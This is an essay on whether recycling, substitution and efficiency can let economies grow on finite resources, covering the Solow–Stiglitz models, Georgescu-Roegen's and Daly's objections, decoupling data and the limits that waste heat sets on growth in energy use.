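Suppose, for example, that factories use 100 tonnes of a metal a year. Recyclers later recover 90 tonnes, and the other 10 end up in dumps, soil and the sea. Suppose also that miners can extract a thousandth of the accumulated waste each year. At first they get almost nothing, and the factories need fresh ore. But once the stockpile of waste reaches 10,000 tonnes, the miners recover 10 tonnes a year, which replaces what the recyclers lose, and the economy needs no new ore.

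The miners still need enough exergy to work through the waste. In the worst case for copper, all the losses become as dilute as the copper in ordinary rock. Getting all of today's copper from such rock would take about a fifth of the world's energy. If the easy nine tenths were recycled, only the last tenth would have to be recovered this way, and recovering it would take about 2%.

Kåberger and Månsson (2001), in *Entropy and economic processes*, did a similar calculation for the whole economy. They found that human activity produces very little entropy compared with natural processes in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface. People could therefore use sunlight to recover scattered elements, and the entropy this produced would replace some of what the same sunlight produces anyway. They criticised both the economists who ignored thermodynamics and those who thought it already limited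 recycling.

A global total can't show whether recovering a particular metal is affordable. Ordinary rock contains about a kilogram of aluminium in every 12 kilograms, but only about a kilogram of silver in every 14,000 tonnes. Kåberger and Månsson recommended that industry rely on the more abundant elements.

### The biosphere as a recycler

Living things have recycled their materials for more than three billion years. Halloy and colleagues estimate that about 10 million kilograms of carbon a second pass through photosynthesis and respiration. The burial that produced coal, oil, gas and peat removed only about 10 kilograms a second, about a millionth of that flow.

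Phosphorus leaks much faster because it has no significant gaseous form that could carry it back from the sea. Roughly 10,000 kilograms circulate each second, and about a tenth of that settles into sediment. Movements of the Earth's crust lift old sediment above the sea, and its erosion makes up the loss. This is Ayres's scheme on a planetary scale, with a leaky cycle and a huge inactive stockpile, although the Earth's internal heat drives the uplift.

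Like wind and rivers, the biosphere is strong evidence that a closed system can keep doing work. It has done so for three billion years, which is longer than anyone needs to plan an economy for, though Georgescu-Roegen could have replied that this isn't forever.

The biosphere is a weaker model for a metal industry. Organisms consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which wind and water carry around without any effort from the organisms. They need only traces of copper, whereas industry needs it in bulk for wire. Phosphorus, which organisms also need, can take tens of millions of years to return from the seabed. A chapter in the National Academies' *The Greening of Industrial Ecosystems* (1994) compares industry to an organism, since both use a flow of energy to process materials and excrete degraded waste. But most of an organism's waste is food for other organisms, none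 of which live on circuit boards.

Even Georgescu-Roegen's tyre dust is partly recyclable in this way. Microbes slowly turn natural rubber into carbon dioxide, from which trees can make new rubber. But tyres also contain 1–2% zinc oxide, and no natural cycle brings the zinc back to a factory.

### How far a tonne goes

If recyclers recover a share r of a metal each time products wear out, a tonne of newly mined metal provides

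1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

tonnes of use in total. That is 10 tonnes at 90% recovery and 100 at 99%. Resilience calculates that after five rounds only 24% of the original material is left at 75% recovery, and 3% at 50%.

The last few percentage points of recovery matter most. For each tonne of metal mined, raising recovery from 50% to 60% adds half a tonne of use, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 50 tonnes. Doubling a product's life also helps, and at 90% recovery it saves as much metal as raising recovery to 95%.

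Thomas Graedel and colleagues, in their 2011 survey *What do we know about metal recycling rates?*, collected estimates of how much of the metal in discarded products recyclers recover for uses that need its particular properties:

| Metal | Share recovered | Tonnes of use per tonne mined |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 52–95% | 2.1–20 |
| Iron | 52–90% | 2.1–10 |
| Aluminium | 42–70% | 1.7–3.3 |
| Nickel | 57–63% | 2.3–2.7 |
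| Copper | 43–53% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Indium, lithium, rare earths | under 1% | 1.0 |

Lithium recovery has risen since then because companies have begun to recycle car batteries. If the world's use of copper stayed constant, recycling would stretch the 217-year supply in known and undiscovered deposits to about 430 years at 50% recovery, 2,200 at 90% and 22,000 at 99%.

Growth in consumption undoes much of the benefit of recycling, because recyclers can collect only what people throw away. If use grows by 3% a year and products last 30 years, discarded products contain only 41% of the metal needed today. Even with perfect recovery, mines would have to supply the other 59%. Grosse, in *Is recycling "part of the solution"?*, concludes that once consumption grows by more than 1% a year, recycling can delay depletion by a few decades at best. For products that last 30 years, recovering 90% of the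 metal would delay the exhaustion of a large deposit by about 16 years at 3% growth and about 110 years at 1% growth.

### How metals get lost

Lead has a high recovery rate because most of it goes into car batteries, which are heavy, much alike and easy to collect. Other uses scatter metal by design. Zinc coatings protect steel by corroding in its place, brake pads wear away as dust, and farmers spray copper compounds on vines to kill fungus.

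Alloying causes a different kind of loss. When recyclers shred a car, some copper wiring gets into the steel scrap. Steelmakers purify molten iron by blowing oxygen through it, which removes elements that react with oxygen more readily than iron does. Copper reacts less readily, so it stays in the metal, and more than a few tenths of a percent can make steel crack during hot rolling. Steelmakers therefore dilute such scrap with new iron or make it into less demanding products, such as reinforcing bars. Blowing oxygen through molten aluminium wouldn't remove most of the metals mixed into it, because aluminium reacts with oxygen more readily than they do and would burn first.

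Complicated products lose more material in recycling because they go through more steps. If collection, dismantling, shredding, sorting and smelting each retain 90% of a metal, only 59% remains. Low-tech Magazine (2018) reported that recyclers could recover only 30% of the materials in the Fairphone 2, a smartphone designed for easy repair.

Some materials are hard to recycle for reasons other than low concentration. Solar panels contain roughly 200 grams of silver per tonne, as much as the ore in many silver mines. But the silver is in thin lines on cells sealed between glass and plastic, and many recyclers recover only the aluminium frame and the glass.

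### Impossible or merely costly

In December 2025 Halloy and colleagues wrote that the second law rules out "perfect industrial recycling" as well as perpetual motion. Their only source for this claim is Giampietro's *On the Circular Bioeconomy and Decoupling* (2019), which is about conflicting definitions of the circular bioeconomy. Earlier in their paper they correctly say that reversing the dispersal of materials takes energy from outside. The Earth receives such energy, so the second law doesn't rule out perfect recycling on Earth.

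They also cite European Union statistics in which recycling supplies only 24% of the metal used. This is recycled metal's share of current use, not the share of discarded metal that recyclers recover, so it can be low even where recovery is excellent if consumption is growing.

Less than a year later, the same four researchers took a more defensible position in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2026). They write that recycling is "not forbidden in principle", but that power, infrastructure and organisation limit how fast people can do it. If an economy uses materials too quickly, they scatter faster than people can gather them.

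The real physical limit on recycling is the supply of exergy. The second law forbids recycling without exergy, and a fixed supply limits how many tonnes people can recover each year, but neither sets a maximum on the share they recover. Halloy and colleagues admit they don't know how much material an economy could process within this limit. If copper production grew by 3% a year for about 130 years, extracting a tenth of the annual output from ordinary rock would then take as much energy as the whole world uses now.

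## Growth models: whether output can rise on ever fewer resources

If copper production grew by 3% a year, it would strain the world's energy supply in little more than a century. But resource optimists mostly mean growth in the value of what people produce, and a country can become richer without using more copper. In 1974 Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz examined the limits of this kind of growth. According to Couix, Solow took up the subject after reading *The Limits to Growth* because he wanted to know what economic theory implied about exhaustible resources. He and Stiglitz each built a mathematical model in which production depends on a finite stock of a resource. Both found conditions under which people could keep up their consumption forever while using less of the stock every year.

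### A finite stock that never runs out

Both models describe production with the formula

Q = K^α R^β L^γ

where Q is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), R is the amount of the resource that people use that year, and L is labour. The exponents give the strength of each input. If α is 0.3, then 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. In competitive markets each exponent also equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of that input, which makes 0.3 for capital and 0.05 for natural resources plausible values.

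Because the formula multiplies the inputs, output is zero without any of the resource. But any positive amount is enough, since more capital can always make up for using less of it. If resource use falls to a thousandth of its former level, capital has to grow by a factor of 1,000^(β/α) to keep output the same, which is the sixth root of 1,000, or only about 3.2.

Suppose that the number of workers stays the same, that capital is worth three years' output and that people save 6% of output. Capital then grows each year by 2% of its original amount. To keep output constant, people can reduce their use of the resource from R0 in the first year to

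R = R0/(1 + 0.02t)⁶

after t years. The exponent is α/β, which is 6. After 50 years capital has doubled and resource use has fallen to a sixty-fourth. Over all future years, total use adds up to R0/(5 × 0.02), or 10 times R0. A stock that would last ten years at the original rate of use therefore lasts forever, and people go on consuming 94% of an unchanging output.

The sum is finite only because α is larger than β. If they were equal, resource use would fall like the terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, whose sum grows without limit, and any finite stock would run out. Saving more would only delay this, because people can't save more than they produce. Solow proved that, with a constant population and no technical progress, people can maintain some level of consumption forever if α exceeds β, and that no plan allows this otherwise. Georgescu-Roegen's argument doesn't rule this out, because he assumed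 that each person's resource use could not fall below some minimum.

The example also assumes that capital never wears out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) point out that a constant rate of decay undermines Solow's result. If 5% of capital wears out each year, replacing it takes 15% of output at the start, 47% once capital has grown 3.2-fold, and all of it at 6.7-fold. Capital can't grow beyond that point, so resource use can't keep falling and the resource eventually runs out. This version of the model therefore fails because of the upkeep of an ever larger stock of equipment, as Jackson objected.

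Stiglitz's version avoids the problem by adding technical progress, which raises output by a fraction λ each year with the same inputs. He also let the population grow at a rate n. Consumption per person can then stay constant forever if

n < λ/β

The right-hand side is the rate at which progress makes the resource more productive. With λ at 1% a year and β at 0.05, it comes to 20% a year. The rate is this high because the resource has little weight in the formula, so a 1% improvement in technique makes up for losing almost a fifth of it. With a constant population and a constant amount of capital, people could use 18% less of the resource every year without producing less, and a supply that would last five years at the current rate of use would never run out. Wear on capital doesn't prevent this, because the amount of capital to maintain never grows. Stiglitz's model even allows a constant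 population to increase its consumption by up to 1.4% a year indefinitely.

### Why the choice of formula decides the answer

Solow acknowledged that his result depends on assuming that output per unit of the resource has no ceiling. With a ceiling, he wrote, a finite stock can yield only a finite total output, and the only consumption that can last forever is zero. Georgescu-Roegen had reached the same conclusion. Solow thought the problem was interesting only if production needed the resource, R, but "the average product of R has no upper bound", so he chose a formula with this property.

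Other formulas are just as easy to write down. They differ in the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas formula it is always 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

1/Q = 0.3/K + 0.05/R + 0.65/L

where each quantity is a multiple of its starting value. All three terms on the right are positive, so 1/Q is always greater than 0.05/R, and output can never exceed 20 times the resource flow. With a thousandth of the original flow, output stays below 2% of its original level however many machines and workers there are.

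The table shows how much output remains when the resource flow shrinks while capital and labour stay the same.

| Resource flow | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 93.3% | 89.1% | 69.0% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 79.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% | 2.0% |

If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the economy can still produce 90% of its former output without any of the resource, but if it is 0.5, output falls to zero. For a 10% cut in the resource, the three formulas give almost the same output, so it is hard to tell which is right using statistics from an economy with plenty of the resource.

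The exponents are also open to dispute. The physicist Reiner Kümmel and his colleagues estimated exponents for energy several times larger than its share of costs. In some of their estimates energy's exponent was larger than capital's, in which case Solow's condition would fail even within his own formula.

### The dispute of 1979

Stiglitz and Georgescu-Roegen argued about this at a 1976 conference, and their papers appeared in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979). Stiglitz looked for evidence in the division of national income. If the elasticity were well below 1, resources that had become scarcer should have taken a rapidly growing share. (In the last row of the table, the resource's share is 98% at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 5% under Cobb-Douglas.) He saw no such shift over the previous hundred years. Land's share had fallen from as much as half to far less, although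 many more people lived on each acre.

He admitted that this evidence was weak. The distant future depends on the elasticity when the resource has almost run out, and he knew of no convincing test of whether the elasticity changes as a resource becomes scarcer. He suspected that the margins of error were wide enough for both sides to keep arguing. He still asked the pessimists to prove their case by showing that substitution was difficult, that tastes would not adapt and that the prospects for better technology were poor.

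Georgescu-Roegen objected that the optimists should first prove that substitution was easy. He compared the economic record to the health of a thirty-year-old. Doctors expect arteries to harden with age only because they have watched millions of people grow old, and nobody has watched another species use up a planet. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show that resource scarcity will eventually stop growth.

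One of his reasons for calling the Cobb-Douglas formula a "conjuring trick" was that making more capital uses up resources, so an ever larger stock of machines would soon exhaust them. Couix shows that this is a mistake. In both models, new capital comes out of the year's output, whose production has already used some of the resource, and the ten-year supply in the example covers all the machines as well.

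His better objection was that capital and resources play different roles in production. Workers and machines transform materials, and more or better machines can only reduce waste. A carpenter with a finer saw makes less sawdust, but no saw can make a table out of less wood than the table contains. Couix accepts this limit for materials, as long as the product stays the same.

Daly argued, in a similar example about houses, that extra saws and carpenters can't replace missing timber. A builder can use bricks instead, but extra trowels and masons can't then replace missing bricks. Sagoff answered that replacing timber with bricks, which Daly had granted was possible, is the kind of substitution economists rely on.

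Sagoff was right about what most optimists have in mind, but Solow's formula has only one resource, so it does not cover a change from timber to bricks. Couix finds three meanings of substitution in Solow's writings: replacing one resource with another, shifting demand towards products that need less of a resource, and adopting techniques that save it. The models describe none of these, because they contain a single resource, a single product and a single kind of capital.

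The two men nearly agreed about what mattered on energy. Stiglitz reported an "informed consensus" among engineers that within a century people would have an essentially boundless supply at reasonable cost, perhaps from the Sun. He admitted that economists had little to add on such questions. Georgescu-Roegen thought that everything depended on finding new sources of energy that people could use safely, and wrote that "no elasticities of some Cobb–Douglas function" could help answer whether such sources could be found.

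### Daly's cake and the replies of 1997

Georgescu-Roegen died in 1994, and Daly edited a special issue of *Ecological Economics* about his work. According to the editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), Daly's article was almost a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, so the journal invited them to respond and then asked other researchers to comment.

Daly repeated his main example in an essay in *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development*. A cook who followed the Solow–Stiglitz formula would need some flour, sugar and eggs, but could make the cake "a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients" by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. With the exponents used above, this would take about 1,440 times as many cooks and ovens. A real cake can't weigh more than its ingredients, so the formula fails when output is measured in kilograms.

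Daly went further and argued that if the ingredients are fixed, another oven adds nothing. The marginal product of capital would then be zero, which would undermine the standard theory of how markets set profits and wages. This overstates the case, because a better oven burns fewer cakes and may bake cakes that customers will pay more for. It adds nothing only if no ingredients are wasted and output is measured by weight.

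Solow agreed that production has to obey the conservation of mass, but said this had not so far been "a controlling factor in the growth of industrial economies". Asked about the entropy law, he called it "of no immediate practical importance" for modelling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe. Thermodynamics does matter in practice to ammonia makers, whose best plants have nearly reached the minimum energy use it allows. But Solow was talking about whole economies, and nobody has shown that such limits have yet slowed national growth.

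In his reply, *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (1997), Stiglitz wrote that the models were meant for "the next 50–60 years". He said that economists wrote them down as if they ran to infinity, but that "no one takes these limits seriously". Ayres reports a similar defence from Solow, with a horizon of 60 or 70 years. This defence is hard to reconcile with the 1974 papers. Couix notes that Solow rejected endless population growth in 1974 as unrealistic on the timescale that matters for finite resources, which suggests that he was thinking of a very long run.

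The shorter horizon would also weaken the optimists' case considerably, because a model that holds for sixty years is no evidence that a finite stock can support an economy forever. The formula could still fail within that horizon, since resource use in the example above falls to a sixty-fourth of its initial level within fifty years, far outside anything economists have observed.

Stiglitz also replied that output means the value of services, not a physical quantity. He pointed out that drinks cans had become lighter and that a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced pounds of calculating machinery. An aluminium can weighed about 21 grams in the early 1970s and weighs about 13 now. It can't become much lighter and still hold the pressure of a fizzy drink, but people can drink from glasses instead.

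Ayres took a middle position. In a 1997 comment quoted by Couix, he granted that every service has "a material base" but denied that a given amount of material can provide only a finite amount of service, arguing that people can reuse, repair and recycle it. He had also written in a 1996 paper that nobody could define a minimum material input for a unit of economic welfare, "with the obvious exception of food and drink". Daly objected that this passage confused output with welfare, and that clothing and shelter looked like obvious exceptions too.

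A person needs about 10 megajoules of food a day, so the food energy needed by eight billion people is roughly a twentieth of the energy the world now uses. Total energy use therefore can't shrink towards zero the way resource use does in Solow's model. But crops get this energy from sunlight, so the need for food doesn't force anyone to use up a finite store.

By 2005 Ayres thought both camps contradicted the facts, and that the pessimists were probably nearer the truth, "but for the wrong reasons". He asked whether people could learn within 200 years to make a barren planet habitable with only sunlight, water and average rock. He thought they could not, because they would have to replace the water cycle, a stable climate, and the plants that make oxygen and food. This is a strong argument against assuming that equipment can replace all of nature. It is weaker against Solow's claim about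 mines and oilfields, because forests can survive after a mine is exhausted if people leave them standing.

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz assumed that resource productivity has no ceiling but never explained what would make this true in the real world. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly pointed to physical limits but never connected them to economic value. Daly's distinction between existing and new techniques could have helped. If a production function describes techniques that exist today, output per unit of resource must have a ceiling, because people know only so many techniques. Accepting this would undermine Solow's result, which relies on capital alone, but Stiglitz's could survive in a different formula because it relies on new techniques.

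Solow later changed his approach, writing in 2009 that it was more realistic to think about the very long run in terms of a "backstop technology", such as solar power, that takes over when an exhaustible resource becomes too expensive. Couix reads this as a concession to his critics. The new approach also shifts the question from exponents to how much exergy people can collect from flows, which engineers can answer.

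### From candles to LEDs

Lighting is a good test of whether productivity can rise without limit because both the service and the energy it uses are measurable. Ayres gives its history, from torches dipped in fat to light-emitting diodes (LEDs), as an example of seemingly endless substitution. The lumen, the unit of light output, weights each colour by the eye's sensitivity to it. The economist William Nordhaus compiled the historical figures in this table.

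| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 0.08 |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 |
| Best LED lamps today | about 200 |
| Ceiling for white light | 250–370 |
| Ceiling for green light | 683 |

An LED produces about 2,600 times as much light per watt as a candle. This figure somewhat overstates the gain, because a candle burns its fuel directly, while a power station wastes most of the heat from its fuel. If the electricity comes from coal, the gain is about 900-fold, which few technologies have matched.

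The last row is an absolute limit. A lamp that turned all its electricity into green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, to which the eye is most sensitive, would give 683 lumens per watt, but everything it lit would look green. Lumens per watt have grown by about 3.5% a year on average since 1800. At that pace, LEDs would reach even the higher estimate for white light in about 18 years and the green limit in about 35.

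The assumption of unlimited productivity is therefore false if output means lumens and the resource is electricity. Lighting behaves like the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, in which output can't exceed a fixed multiple of the resource flow. This limit wasn't apparent during two centuries of rapid progress, because an exponential curve would have fitted the record quite well until recently.

The gains also did not reduce the energy people used for lighting. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the average person in Britain used about 6,500 times as much artificial light in 2000 as in 1800, while lamps had become only about 1,000 times as efficient. Better lamps made light so cheap that people lit whole streets, offices and stadiums.

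### Whether the value of light has a ceiling

Stiglitz would reply that people value what light lets them do rather than the amount of light, and that even a small reading lamp wastes nearly all of its light. When someone reads a printed page, only about one part in 45,000 of the light that falls on the paper enters the reader's eyes, and the rest goes elsewhere in the room or turns to heat in the paper. A display that sent light only into the eyes could in principle make the same page visible with a tiny fraction of the power. The eyes would still need some light, so reading this way also has a minimum energy requirement.

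Light by itself probably has a maximum value for each person. An office worker is comfortable at about 500 lumens per square metre, but many times that is glare, and people buy curtains so they can sleep in the dark. Once everyone has as much light as they want, more of it adds no value, even if it is free.

Measuring the value is harder than Stiglitz's reply suggests. By Nordhaus's figures, an average worker in 1800 had to work for more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a modern bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. In 1992 it took less than half a second. Keeping ten such bulbs on for a four-hour evening uses 32,000 lumen-hours, which would have cost about 170 hours of work at the 1800 price and about 14 seconds at the 1992 price. The 1800 price overstates the value of that light, because nobody then would have bought so much, while the 1992 price leaves out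 most of the benefit. The growth in the value of light over two centuries can therefore look enormous or slight, depending on which year's prices are used.

It is also uncertain whether total output can grow forever. People who no longer want more light can still want something new, such as films or video calls, but each new activity takes some exergy and some of a person's time, and both are limited. If the supply of exergy and the number of people stay constant, growth must eventually come from making each hour and each joule worth more. It is not known whether physical law limits how far that value can rise.

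### Economies that grow on less energy and material

Statistics can at least show whether resource use has begun to grow more slowly than output, which economists call relative decoupling, or to fall while output grows, which they call absolute decoupling.

World energy use is still growing, but more slowly than output, so the decoupling is only relative. The IEA found that energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024, while output grew by 3.2%. In late 2025 it estimated that the energy used per unit of output would fall by 1.8% that year. That was faster than the average of about 1.3% a year since 2019, but too slow to offset economic growth of around 3%. At the 2023 climate conference, governments set a goal of raising the rate of decline to 4% a year by 2030. If they met it and output grew by 3% a year, energy use would fall by about 1% a year.

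The record for materials is worse. The UN's International Resource Panel estimates that people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of ore, fuel, crops and building minerals in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. Economic output grew roughly fivefold in that time, so each dollar of output now takes about 30% less material, but nearly all of this improvement came before 2000. Tonnage is a crude measure of depletion, however, because about half of the total is sand, gravel and similar minerals, which are in no danger of running out globally.

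Some rich economies have achieved absolute decoupling of energy use from output. Between 2006 and 2023, the European Union's primary energy use, which includes losses in power stations, fell by about 20% while its output grew by about 20%. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by about 2.4% a year, while output grew by only about 1% a year. At the same rate of improvement, a world economy growing by 3% a year would still use more energy each year.

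Part of the European decline arises because statisticians count a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant as almost three kilowatt-hours of fuel, but one from a wind turbine as a single kilowatt-hour. Replacing coal with wind therefore reduces primary energy use even if people use just as much electricity. The energy that reached European consumers fell by only about a seventh. The larger fall in primary energy use is still more relevant to depletion, because wind power doesn't use up a stored resource. Some of the decline also came after 2021, when gas became very expensive and factories cut production.

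Imports also hide some resource use. When a country closes its steelworks and buys foreign steel, its own energy and ore consumption fall, but the world's may not. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated each country's material footprint, which counts the raw materials that went into what it consumed, wherever they came from. They found that a country with 10% more output typically had a material footprint about 6% larger. Several rich countries that seemed to have reduced their material use had not done so once imports were included.

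A shift from manufacturing to services can reduce energy use per dollar of output only once. American service businesses directly use a quarter to a third as much energy per dollar of output as industry does. Suppose industry makes up a fifth of the economy and uses four times as much energy per dollar as services. Even if services replaced all of it, energy use would fall by only 37.5%, and growth of 2% a year would cancel the saving in 24 years. Service workers also spend their wages on things that use energy, such as cars, flights and heated houses.

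Ayres and the economist Benjamin Warr measured the useful work, such as motion and high-temperature heat, that Americans got from their energy after losses in engines and furnaces. Economic output followed this quantity closely for most of the twentieth century. If it must always do so, the economy can use less energy per unit of output only by converting energy more efficiently, and those savings will stop when machines approach their physical limits. But the link weakened after the mid-1970s, and past correlation doesn't show that output can never grow faster than useful work.

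Europe's experience is good evidence that a large, rich economy can grow for almost two decades while using less energy. But it isn't evidence for Solow's path, in which resource use falls to a thousandth of its initial level, because a 20% cut in the resource lowers output by only a little over 1% in all three formulas in the table. A year or two of ordinary technical progress would make up that loss.

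## Waste heat and the far future: how long a finite store can last

Even with an unlimited supply of clean energy, people could not keep increasing their energy use on Earth forever. Nearly all the energy people use soon turns into heat, whether it moves a car, lights a room or grinds copper ore. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

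### How waste heat warms the Earth

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. To keep its temperature steady, the Earth has to radiate the 240 watts per square metre that it absorbs from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add waste heat to this balance. If people release Q watts per square metre, then

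240 + Q = τσT⁴

where T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ allows for the atmosphere, which sends part of the radiation back down. The average surface temperature is now about 288 K, and Q is close to zero. If the atmosphere stays the same, τ and σ cancel out, leaving

T = 288 × (1 + Q/240)^(1/4)

People use about 19 terawatts, or 0.037 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. By this formula, the resulting heat warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, over 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters today outside large cities.

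Steady growth in energy use would change this. The American physicist Tom Murphy popularized the calculation and used it in a 2022 article in *Nature Physics* on the limits to economic growth. He chose a rate of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten every century.

| Years from now | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
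| 200 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 37 | 11 |
| 400 | 370 | 76 |

After 400 years the average surface temperature would be about 91 °C, and it would reach the boiling point of water a few years later.

The formula probably underestimates the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to warm the Earth by about 3 °C, whereas the formula gives 1.1 °C. But correcting for this hardly changes the dates. If the true warming is three times as large, the Earth would reach each temperature about 50 years sooner. Halving the waste heat through better efficiency would delay each date by only 30 years.

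### When growth would have to stop

The next table applies the same formula to three danger points. Balbi and Lingam chose 6 °C because one modelling study found that a rapid rise of that size might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide. At about 42 °C, water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes, so the Earth would slowly lose its oceans.

| Danger point | Warming (°C) | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth |
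|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems collapse | 6 | 630 | 270 |
| Oceans start to escape into space | 42 | 850 | 370 |
| Average surface reaches 100 °C | 85 | 940 | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam give a limit of about 1,000 years at 1% growth, counted from 1800. Energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since then, so less time remains than their figure suggests.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, call the boiling point the "Kelvin limit". They calculate that the Earth would reach it in 10/r years, where r is the yearly growth rate, or 1,000 years at 1% and 333 at 3%. These times are slightly too long because their equation leaves out the greenhouse effect and so starts from a surface temperature of 255 K. Starting from 288 K gives 9.3/r, or 930 years at 1%.

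Growth in energy use shortens the life of a fuel store just as drastically. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds about 16 trillion exajoules. At today's rate of energy use it would last 25 billion years, far longer than the Sun. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would last about 880 years, and waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable before people had burned a thousandth of it.

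These dates are not forecasts, because growth rates change. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat from human energy use would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. World energy use was then growing by about 5% a year, and growth has since slowed to about 2%. But the calculation proves that energy use on Earth can't keep growing exponentially for more than a few centuries, whatever engineers invent.

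### What the limit allows

Waste heat limits how fast people can use energy, but not how much they can use in total. By the formula, releasing about 1,700 terawatts of heat would warm the Earth by 1 °C. That is 90 times what people use now. If feedbacks triple the warming, about 30 times current use would be enough. Weinberg and Hammond's 32,000 breeder reactors would have released about 400 terawatts, enough to warm the Earth by between a quarter and three quarters of a degree.

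Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Georgescu-Roegen was not quite right that it adds none, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb light that would otherwise have gone back into space. If the ground reflects 20% of the light and a panel reflects 5% and turns 23% into electricity, the Earth absorbs up to about 0.65 joules of additional heat for each joule of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three. Solar power on Earth also has a ceiling, because if energy use grew 2.3% a year, in just under 400 years people would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

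Optimists can reply that the value of output may keep growing while energy use stays constant, but Murphy doubts this. If output grew by 2% a year for 300 years and total spending on energy stayed the same, energy's share of the economy would fall to less than a three-hundredth of what it is now. He thinks it absurd that something indispensable could become so cheap, since a single rich person could buy up the whole supply. But if people competed for a fixed supply, its price would rise, and a rising price doesn't by itself stop growth. In Solow's formula, for example, the resource keeps a constant share of income however large output becomes. Murphy's argument makes cheap energy implausible in such an economy, but it doesn't show that the value of output must stop growing.

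Industry could also move into space, where its waste heat would not warm the Earth. It would still have to radiate that heat, and radiating a gigawatt at 300 K takes about 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided panels, which is large but feasible. Alternatively, people could offset the heat from industry on Earth by shading the planet or making it more reflective, though this would leave less sunlight for crops and solar panels.

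Moving into space would postpone the end of exponential growth by less than 2,000 years. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,330 years. If they then spread to other stars, and stars are evenly scattered, the energy available would grow with the volume of the settled region, so its radius would have to grow a third as fast, by about 0.77% a year. At a radius of 130 light years, the edge would have to move outwards at the speed of light. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, this would happen after about 1,800 years, and growth would then have to slow down even if nothing else limited it.

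Both of the 2026 papers that connect this limit with artificial intelligence rely on large assumptions. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that the world's entire energy use grows by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, and so reaches the Kelvin limit in 67 years. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If growth started from that amount alone, it would take about 105 years to reach the limit, and demand would have to grow several millionfold without a pause. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, suggest that advanced AI could act as a "planetary Maxwell's Demon" by reducing the energy that people waste through bad planning, bureaucracy and war. Unlike Maxwell's imaginary being, such a system would only improve efficiency, for example by finding better routes for ships. Zhu and Zhu suppose that one joule of computing might save ten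 elsewhere, but offer no measurement. Even if AI eliminated nine tenths of all energy use, growth of 2.3% a year would cancel the saving in a century.

### The solar system as an exhaustible stock

If energy use stops growing, a finite store can last much longer, though something may still limit it over billions of years. One possible limit is the stock that Lozada defined, which is how much entropy can still increase before the solar system's heat death, when everything in it will be at one temperature. If people make entropy rise faster, heat death will come sooner.

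Lozada imagines a planner who decides how much people should consume each year, and who values both the time left before this heat death and people's well-being until then. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, published by the economist Harold Hotelling in 1931, a mine owner extracts ore at a pace that makes the profit on the last tonne extracted each year rise at the rate of interest. In Lozada's model, the quantity that rises at the interest rate is the benefit of a little more consumption divided by the entropy it adds.

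Suppose that well-being rises with the square root of consumption and that the added entropy rises with its square. With an interest rate of 1%, consumption falls by about 0.67% a year under the best plan. For an ordinary mine, where each tonne consumed uses up one tonne, consumption would fall by 2% a year. Consumption is spread more evenly in the entropy case because a year of high consumption adds a disproportionate amount of entropy.

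The model makes Georgescu-Roegen's idea precise by replacing his "stock of low entropy" with a stock of possible entropy change. But Lozada doubts that the limit matters in practice. He cites Kåberger and Månsson's estimate that natural processes on Earth produce about 15,000 times as much entropy as human energy use. The human share is far smaller still if the Sun is included, because the Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much power as people use. Taken literally, the model implies that five billion years of human energy use at today's level would bring the heat death forward by about two hours. Even that overstates the effect, because burning coal doesn't make the Sun burn faster.

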